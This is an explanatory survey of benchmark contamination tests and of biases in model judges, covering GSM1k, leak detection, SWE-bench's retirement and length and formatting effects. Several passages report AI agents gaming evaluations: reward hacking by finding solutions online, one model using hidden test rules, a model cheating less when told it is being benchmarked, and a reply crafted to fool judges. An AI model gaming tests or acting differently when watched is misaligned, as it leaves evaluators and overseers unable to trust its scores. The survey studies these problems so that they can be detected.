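Outsiders usually can't see a released model's training data, let alone plant questions in it. But they can write new questions and check whether the model's score drops, or use prompts that might make it reproduce a test's text.

### A second version of GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, the set of school maths word problems. A team at the data company Scale AI had people write the 1,205 new problems and initially kept them private.

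The team wanted the new problems to be as hard as the old ones. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and, without help from a language model, wrote another that needed the same number of steps. A second person solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answers differed. Language models tend to do worse with large numbers, so the team also removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

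They then checked whether the new problems matched the old ones. They showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and rewarded them for spotting the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems were about as hard for people or slightly easier. The team also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which had trained on text from before GSM8K existed, and found little difference between their scores on the two tests. This check is weaker because both models are so bad at maths that they would do poorly on either test.

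Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models dropped at nearly every size. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, scored about the same on both tests. With roughly 1,200 problems in each test, chance could shift the gap by about three points for a model that gets 80% right, so a small drop in one model is weak evidence. A consistent drop across a family of models is much stronger evidence.

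The models whose scores dropped could still do maths. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama-2-70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

Zhang and colleagues thought that the strongest models might have small drops because their developers had filtered the data carefully, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. They leaned towards the second explanation, since Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and Mistral was unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Strong models also have less room to gain from having seen the questions, since a model that could solve 95% of GSM8K without seeing them can gain at most five percentage points.

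### What a drop can mean

A model can score lower on new questions because it had seen the old ones, because the new ones are harder, or because its skill depends on familiar wording or formats. The human tests make harder questions an unlikely explanation for the GSM1k drops, but they can't distinguish between the other two explanations.

To look for leakage more directly, Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to the text of GSM8K's test questions, since models usually give more to text they have trained on. Models that gave the questions higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, but there were big exceptions. The base version of Mixtral-8x22B gave the questions the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version gave them the highest, yet the two had similar drops. The Llemma models, whose training data contained a few GSM8K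 questions, gave the test questions high probability but barely dropped.

A version of Mistral trained with a method called Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, though it gave the test fairly low probability. The team suspected that Math-Shepherd's reward model had passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems, even if the problems never appeared in the training data. They also suggested that some developers had trained on similar questions or kept whichever version of a model scored best on the benchmark.

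GSM1k probably does not detect much of the effect of practice on similar questions. If people can barely tell GSM1k from GSM8K, training on GSM8K-style problems should help with both. A small drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k is good evidence against heavy memorization, but a model with that result may still have had the kind of preparation that gave newer models their advantage on GSM8K in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study.

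### Altered and dated questions

Some recent tests change familiar tasks. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. For *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a Chinese research team reran the comparison between the original and altered tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 83.8% and 68.0%.

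These drops are larger than any on GSM1k, but their cause is less clear. The rerun had no equivalent of GSM1k's timed human tests, and an extra requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong. Some of the drop matters whatever its cause, because users need models to follow requirements such as lowercase filenames.

Evaluators can also use questions that appeared after the model was trained. As Ganhotra explains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), LiveCodeBench collects coding problems by date. Annual competitions such as AIME also supply new problems, though their difficulty can vary from year to year. The protection is also temporary, since a model trained in 2026 may well have seen AIME 2025, which was new to any model trained in 2024.

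### Finishing a truncated problem

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used old and new maths tests to look for memorized text. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the model reproduced the rest exactly. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, for comparison.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
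| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one case the team cut a problem off even earlier, after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and solved it. Llama generated a different question about divisors.

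Guessing how the problems end can't easily explain these results. Llama almost never completed a problem, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 but none of the 30 from AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba released the model. But when the team supplied 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed 3, presumably because the last few words are often predictable.

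When given only 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Its training data therefore almost certainly contained many of these problems. We can't tell from this how many points the leak added to its normal score, because the model may have recalled a question and then worked out the answer, and it could probably have solved many of the problems without seeing them before.

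The finding is relevant to the experiments with models distilled from R1 and with 1,000 Gemini traces, which also started from Qwen2.5 models and reported scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Wu and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter versions, but the larger ones may have been trained on the same problems. This is less of a concern for the results of Guha and colleagues, because they include a large gain on AIME 2025, which Qwen2.5's pre-training data can't have contained.

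Leaked questions may also have misled researchers about training methods. Other teams had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score even with random rewards, while the same procedure barely helped Llama. Wu and colleagues repeated this, then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and powers. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but random rewards didn't.

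They concluded that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve memorized material. That's plausible, but long arithmetic also requires different skills from competition maths, so leakage wasn't the only difference between the two tests. Format also explains some of the original gain. The standard chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is, sharply lowered the base model's score, and much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model could get without the template.

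### Base models that write out the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes a stricter search, in which the prompt contains no part of the leaked question. The team gave four base models several solved examples followed by a test question. Testers normally stop the model after its answer, but the team let it keep writing. A base model will then write more questions in the same format, which it has to make up if it has never seen the test.

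Some of the models wrote out real test questions instead. The team counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, along with any options and the reference answer, allowing for differences in capitals and spacing. For most coding problems, that meant reproducing the benchmark's own solution, since a different program that worked didn't count. These are some of the leak rates from the 20 benchmarks:

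| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (hard science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande (everyday reasoning) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

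After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in the order they appear in the test and kept the misspelling "examble". This is hard to explain without a leak. The order suggests that ERNIE had trained on a copy of the test file, not just on scattered questions quoted online.

WinoGrande is an exception. Its questions come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one can write the other even if the test did not leak into its training data. That probably explains why all four models have similar rates.

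The strict rule also misses leaks. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with extra tests and different reference solutions, and ERNIE's leak rate on it was only 6.1%. ERNIE had seen those problems but usually didn't reproduce the newer solutions. A model with a leak rate of zero may therefore still have seen the test problems.

### What the leaked questions were worth

The team's Anti-Hack score counts every leaked question as wrong and keeps the total number of questions the same. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Twelve questions leaked, and the model got 11 of those right. Its Anti-Hack score is

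**(80 − 11) ÷ 100 = 69%**

Another approach is to drop the leaked questions altogether:

**(80 − 11) ÷ (100 − 12) = 78%**

The 69% is a lower bound on what the model would have scored without the leak, because it counts all 12 leaked questions as wrong. The 78% is what the model would have scored if it had done as well on the leaked questions as on the others. This is an upper bound if the leaked questions were at least as hard for the model as the rest. If they were easier, the true figure could be higher, up to the reported 80% as long as the leak never turned a right answer into a wrong one. If the search missed any leaks, even 69% could be too high.

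The two methods give very different results for ERNIE. The last column below is calculated from the study's figures.

| Benchmark | Reported score | Anti-Hack score | Score with leaked questions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 |

The search found leaks of all but six of the 164 HumanEval problems. ERNIE solved those six, but a score based on so few problems is nearly useless. GSM8K gives a better comparison because more than 250 questions remained. ERNIE solved about 92% of the leaked questions and 86% of the others. It may be good at school maths regardless of the leak, or it may have memorized many of the remaining questions without writing them out word for word. New questions in the style of GSM1k would help distinguish these explanations.

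For models with few detected leaks, the bounds are narrow enough to be useful. DeepSeek's average across the 20 benchmarks fell from 78.0 to 76.5, and Tencent's from 79.9 to 78.6, so detected leaks can explain very little of either model's score.

### An agent that knew unstated rules

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports the result of an audit by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker at R40 Research, dated 3 November 2026. They tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents (models that use software tools) carry out through a computer's command line, with hidden tests to check the results. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model described rules from the hidden tests as if they were in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. The paper's abstract cites MaxxBench alongside this audit, but MaxxBench measures performance on altered tasks.

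*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the audit with one attempt per task and found possible hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro (14.3%) and 1 of 63 for K3. With so few tasks, 14.3% is statistically compatible with the original 23.3%, but the difference between the two models is unlikely to be chance. The paper also started each model's reasoning with a request to list its instructions. K3.1 Pro then listed possible hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 in 6. A language model judged these cases, so some may be mistakes.

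A model might also guess a rule. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach without mentioning vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed the four ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give typical ranges for each voice, so a well-read model could have worked out something similar. According to LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, the older K3 already mentioned a "grader" constantly in its reasoning, even when there wasn't one. But K3 rarely or never stated hidden rules in the Terminal-Bench audits, so a habit of thinking about tests can't alone explain the newer model's results.

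Other cases are harder to explain as guesswork. In a task about radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction that seemed physically justified, then rejected it on the mistaken grounds that its instructions forbade it. Its answer nevertheless fell within the range that the hidden test accepts. Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule, and the model still followed the hidden rule.

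The cause is probably post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as built on the same base as K3, with much more reinforcement learning. If Moonshot used these tasks or close copies for that training, the hidden tests would have rewarded the model for following rules it had never read, and it could have learned them by trial and error. This is speculation, since outsiders can't see the training data. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and neither audit estimates how many of those points depend on hidden rules.

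### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real problems in open-source software, then runs the project's tests on the result. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after people had filtered faulty tasks out of the original SWE-bench, and its scores became standard in model announcements. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark on 23 February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two main reasons, flawed tests and leaked tasks, and discusses leakage in relation to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

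Ganhotra explains that some tests were too narrow and could fail a working solution because a function's name differed from the one in the official solution. Others were too wide and checked for behaviour that the task description never mentioned. Such flaws lower the scores of models that haven't seen the official solutions. Leakage raises scores, and it can also help a model pass a flawed test, because a model that has seen the official solution can reproduce the expected name. At the top of the leaderboard, where models had solved most of the fair tasks, a further gain could come largely from having seen the answers.

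OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but retracted the recommendation in July 2026 after finding that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If most of the broken tasks reject correct solutions, 80.3% is higher than a model would be likely to score legitimately. But some of the flaws may make tasks easier, and Ganhotra notes that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't check.

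Developers still report such scores, with warnings. OpenAI added a note about evidence of memorization to the SWE-bench Pro score when it announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said that its checks had flagged some of the problems. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on the tasks that pass the audits.

### Agents that cheat

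An agent can also pass a test without solving the task or having seen it before. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* calls this reward hacking and says it most often involves finding solutions on the internet. Runs that do so now score zero, and submitters must provide a full record of every successful run. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives tentative results from an unfinished benchmark of how often agents cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, mostly in two of the environments. Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, cheated in about 30%. Some models may behave better when they know they are being tested. In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same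 mention made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

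## What model judges and human raters reward

A win rate depends on a judge's choices, so a model can raise it without having seen any test answers by writing in a way the judge favors. To find out what judges reward, researchers change one feature of an answer, such as its length, while keeping the content fixed, and see whether the verdict changes.

### How paired judging works

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair of MT-Bench answers twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. A model won only if GPT-4 chose its answer both times, and they counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

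They compared GPT-4's choices with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. The 85% agreement they reported leaves out ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with these experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time. Judges choosing at random would agree 33% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this kind of luck:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

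A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For GPT-4 and the experts, kappa is (0.66 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or 0.49.

Much newer judges do about the same on this test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a kappa of 0.51. With ties excluded, it agreed with people 85% of the time. The paper attributes the gap between those two figures to chance agreement. But 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 even if judges agreed with people by chance a third of the time, so most of the gap probably comes from excluding ties.

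Agreement also depends on how far apart the models are in quality. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time when one model was much better, but only about 70% of the time when the two were close. Judges are therefore least reliable for testing the usual claim about a new imitation model, that the student has almost caught up with its teacher.

### Order of presentation

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of two answers affects a model judge's verdict. They had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which gave them pairs of similar answers, and showed each pair to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs, favoured the first answer in 30%, and favoured the second in 5%. Anthropic's Claude v1 favoured the first answer in 75%. This was a hard test, since even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart.

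Judging each pair of answers in both orders stops either model from benefiting from its position, but it loses information. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four older open-weight families and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed after a swap, more than the 50% expected if the judges chose at random. When evaluators count every reversal as a tie, win rates move towards 50% and real differences between models look smaller.

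Swapping the order of the answers can make a judge less accurate. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73% to 62% because contradictory verdicts were counted as ties, even though one answer in each pair was right.

Soumik also reported almost no position bias in five judges released in 2024 and 2025. But that test used pairs of identical answers, which even the 2023 judges rated as ties, so it could easily miss a bias that appears only when the answers differ.

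### Length, and how AlpacaEval corrects for it

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges reward length alone, using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list and put the reworded copy in front of the original, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

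Length had a large effect on AlpacaEval, a popular automatic leaderboard. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with baseline answers, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and estimates the probability that each of the model's answers is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that asking GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

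They corrected for length by fitting this equation to the judge's preferences:

**P(model wins) = logistic[θ(m) − θ(b) + φ × tanh(d ÷ s) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) × γ(x)]**

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers give higher probabilities. The terms are:

- θ(m) and θ(b) are the general strengths of the model and the baseline.
- d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so that each extra paragraph matters less than the one before.
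- φ is how strongly length affects the judge's preference between these two models.
- γ(x) is how difficult request x is for the baseline, and ψ(m) and ψ(b) describe how much each model's chances depend on that difficulty.

After fitting the equation, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the resulting probabilities over all requests. This average estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of equal length.

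Suppose a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with θ(m) − θ(b) = −0.4, and its answer is one standard deviation longer. Let φ be 0.8 and the difficulty term be zero. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term adds 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The total is 0.21, which gives the model a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%, so the model appeared better than the baseline only because its answer was longer.

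The correction had similar effects on the real leaderboard, where it moved GPT-4 ahead of a Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel. Snorkel's model wrote answers about 28% longer than the baseline's, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. GPT-4, which wrote much shorter answers, rose from 23.6% to 38.1%.

The corrected ranking also matched human votes on Chatbot Arena more closely. Across 38 models, the correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If it is real, the judge had been rewarding length more than people do.

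The length correction is incomplete. After it, the win rates of the verbose and concise versions of GPT-4 Turbo still ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a Llama model whose corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length its developers asked for. The equation can also overcorrect, by penalizing answers that are longer because they cover more.

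Dubois and colleagues pointed out that the same method works for other features. In 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators introduced a similar adjustment for human votes, called style control. The site normally estimates a strength β for each model, such that model A beats model B with probability logistic[β(A) − β(B)]. Style control adds terms for the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. These terms account for the part of the votes that style can predict, and the site ranks models by the strengths estimated alongside them. The adjustment does not correct for other ways of raising a score, such as privately testing many versions of a model and releasing the best one.

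### Formatting and tone

Formatting had a much larger effect than length in Soumik's experiments. Soumik made 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown such as headings and bullet points. The score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted answer minus the share in which it preferred the plain one. An unbiased judge would score zero. The length column gives the equivalent score for 50 other pairs, in which a model had made one answer nearly three times as long by adding filler.

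| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is very rough because it comes from only two people, but the gap is large. Asking a model judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict reduced the bias without removing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, for example, fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

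This is a concern for imitation models because formatting is among the things they copy best. The Berkeley imitation models learned to use lists in almost exactly the same cases as ChatGPT, but many of their benchmark scores barely changed.

Human raters also have biases. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers generated answers of varying assertiveness and had people rate them and mark their errors. The raters preferred the more assertive answers and were less likely to notice factual errors in them. Overall ratings also gave too little weight to factual accuracy and consistency. The researchers found preliminary evidence that training on such ratings makes a model more assertive, which would make its errors harder to spot.

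This makes it more plausible that the Berkeley crowd workers missed errors in the copies' confident answers, but it isn't proof, because those workers rated a different set of answers.

### A judge's preference for its own text

Model judges may also favour their own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. The team thought these results were too limited to establish a bias, since the judges also favoured some other models.

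The main difficulty is that a strong judge often writes the better answer and is right to prefer it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that, on tasks with known correct answers, stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but much of this preference was justified. The harmful cases, in which a judge preferred its own wrong answer, were concentrated on tasks the judge was bad at. These cases were less common when the judge reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

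A judge that can't solve a problem may also prefer a wrong answer from any model because it can't detect the mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) accounted for this by comparing a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples that earlier studies had counted as self-preference remained statistically significant. Those examples contained about 90% of the total measured effect, so the bias seems real but less common than earlier work had suggested.

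Awuni and colleagues tested whether model judges favor answers from other models in their own family over answers from rival families. They excluded each judge's own answers. Qwen judges supported Qwen answers 16 points more than the others, while Yi judges showed no such preference for Yi answers. But Qwen's answers were also the best of the four families' and Yi's were the worst, so the difference may reflect answer quality as well as bias.

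The team therefore compared how Qwen answers did with a Qwen judge and with the other three judges, which keeps the quality of the answers fixed. By this measure, the bias was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, and 6.7 points on average across the four families. Familiarity may explain much of this bias. Judges assigned each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned to tokens of other text, and adjusting for this removed 61% of the effect.

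A bias of this size matters most when models' scores are close. In the AlpacaEval top ten that Awuni and colleagues examined, the typical gap between neighbouring models was about one point. When the gaps are wide, changing the judge may not affect the order. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three produced the same ranking. Mistral Large placed two competitors above itself.

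### When the judge is related to the teacher

A student trained on GPT-4o's answers writes somewhat like GPT-4o. If GPT-4o then judges the student, any preference it has for its own style can benefit the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage in their paper of the same name. It affects imitation models more than others because developers tend to use the strongest available model both to write the training data and to judge the result.

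The team used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 requests, and the team trained a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, with the two teachers as judges. For each student, they calculated

**gain = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both judges) ÷ average win rate from both judges**

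and the leakage score is the average of the two students' gains. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, so the gain is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. Gemini's student wins 60% of the time with Gemini as judge and 40% with GPT-4o, so its gain is also 20%, and so is the leakage score.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
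|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with large scores include Gemini, possibly because GPT-4o and Llama write alike or judge answers by similar criteria, so neither much prefers its own student to the other's. The score measures only how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students. It can't show which judge is biased or which student people would prefer.

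The effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as teachers of the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% when the teachers were the judges, 8.9% when the judges were the closely related GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 2.8% when they were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The score also rose with the share of the training data that came from a teacher's answers, and the team found no share below which the effect disappeared.

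Much of the judges' preference for their own students seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, but a small text classifier identified the right student 82% of the time, so each teacher had left traces in its student's writing. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. Leakage was also lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths problems.

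These results bear on the 2023 comparisons, in which GPT-4 judged Vicuna and the Berkeley copies, both trained largely on ChatGPT's outputs. The teacher and judge were related but from different generations, and leakage was small in the most similar setup the team tested. A comparison with human votes suggests a larger problem. Li and colleagues collected human-rated comparisons between other models and students related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. Measured against the human ratings, GPT-4 wrongly chose the student more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 percentage points. This could reflect leakage, but GPT-4's other biases could also have contributed, because the comparison is with people and not with an unrelated model judge.

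The team's evidence from public leaderboards is weak. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of only 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on a leaderboard ranked by human votes. Many other differences between the two leaderboards could explain this gap.

Telling GPT-4 to avoid the bias didn't help. Correcting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the 17.8-point difference to 7.3. Developers can also add an unrelated judge. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a team evaluating an AI dental hygiene coach used a judge from neither student model's family as a control when checking whether judges favoured students from their own families. The team also checked whether a Claude judge favoured students trained on text Claude wrote.

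### Winning without an answer

Even a "null model", which returns the same irrelevant text to every request, can mislead judges into scoring it highly. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that such a model could earn a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, even with the length correction, and that it also did very well on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

The researchers wrote the reply to manipulate the judge, so the result is weak evidence of how much an ordinary model gains by accident. It does show that a model can achieve a high win rate without doing what anyone asked. A person reading a few of the answers would have noticed the problem at once, and a program that checked for identical replies would have detected it too.

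### Preference and correctness

Zheng and colleagues defended human preference as a direct measure of how useful a chatbot is. In their example, plain LLaMA-13B picked an option in a multiple-choice question about bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve. When the user asked how the purchases would affect daily life, LLaMA repeated fragments of the options, while Vicuna explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs. A benchmark that scored only the chosen option would miss most of what the user cares about. Good formatting can also make an answer more useful, for example when someone is following a recipe.

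This is a good reason to measure preference, but not to treat a win rate as a measure of accuracy. Agreement with people is a reasonable target for a judge meant to predict what they will like. Zheng and colleagues themselves recommended using preference tests alongside benchmarks of ability. The defence also doesn't cover judges that reward a feature much more than people do, as most of Soumik's judges did with formatting.

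Norman and colleagues' results show how far the two goals can diverge. They compared judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record what people preferred, and on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct. These are some of their results, leaving out ties:

| Judge | Agreement with people (MT-Bench) | Agreement with correct labels (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
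| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |

All six judges look about equally good at predicting people's preferences. But on questions with a correct answer, GPT-4o and Llama chose the wrong one about a third of the time. Checking these judges only against human preferences would not have revealed this weakness. The best judges now do well on both tests, so whether a developer has to choose between preference and correctness depends partly on which judge they use.

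*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) introduces SOS-Bench, which combines 19 benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and safety, and reports that judges' preferences did not correlate with those measures. When four judges also scored each model's style, the style scores predicted their overall scores almost perfectly. This doesn't prove that style decided the overall scores, because a judge that likes an answer may give it high marks for everything. In that case, a judge's separate marks for style and accuracy would be much less informative than they seem.

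### Which biases remain in 2026

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same tests on two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and on five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Judges sometimes change their verdicts for no reason, so the team measured

**excess = share of verdicts changed by the edit − share changed by sending the same prompt again**

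If swapping two answers changes 10% of verdicts and simply repeating the prompt changes 4%, the excess is 6 points.

Position bias has shrunk the most. Its excess was 37 and 21 points for the two older judges but at most 6 for the 2026 ones. Norman and colleagues found more variation when they showed judges every pair in both orders and measured how far the share of first answers chosen differed from 50%. The difference was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from 2025. The Qwen model gave almost the same verdicts each time it repeated the test, so a consistent judge can still be biased.

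The effect of answer order also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed by only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But when it compared summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) records 908 cases in which its verdict depended on order, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. Evaluators therefore need to swap the answers even with a recent judge.

Model judges' old preference for longer answers has also faded, and in some tests it has reversed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, though their test didn't control for answer quality. When Lukassen and colleagues added redundant sentences to the better of two answers, all five 2026 judges marked it down enough for the team to call the penalty a bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded such padding. The penalty may be partly fair, since both answers were correct and padding could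 have removed the better one's only advantage, its clarity.

Tone affects 2026 judges about as much as older ones. Lukassen and colleagues tested this using answers that a model had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful without changing the conclusion. Invented citations, which can count against an answer, also affected 2026 judges about as much as older ones. Here too, the rewriting may have made some answers less clear, and nobody asked people to judge the same pairs.

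Averaged over all the tests, the excess was 14.0 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o, and between 8.6 and 11.3 for the five newer judges. By this measure, the 2026 judges are no less biased overall than GPT-4o. They react less to order but more to some other features. The average depends heavily on which tests the team included, so it is only a rough guide.

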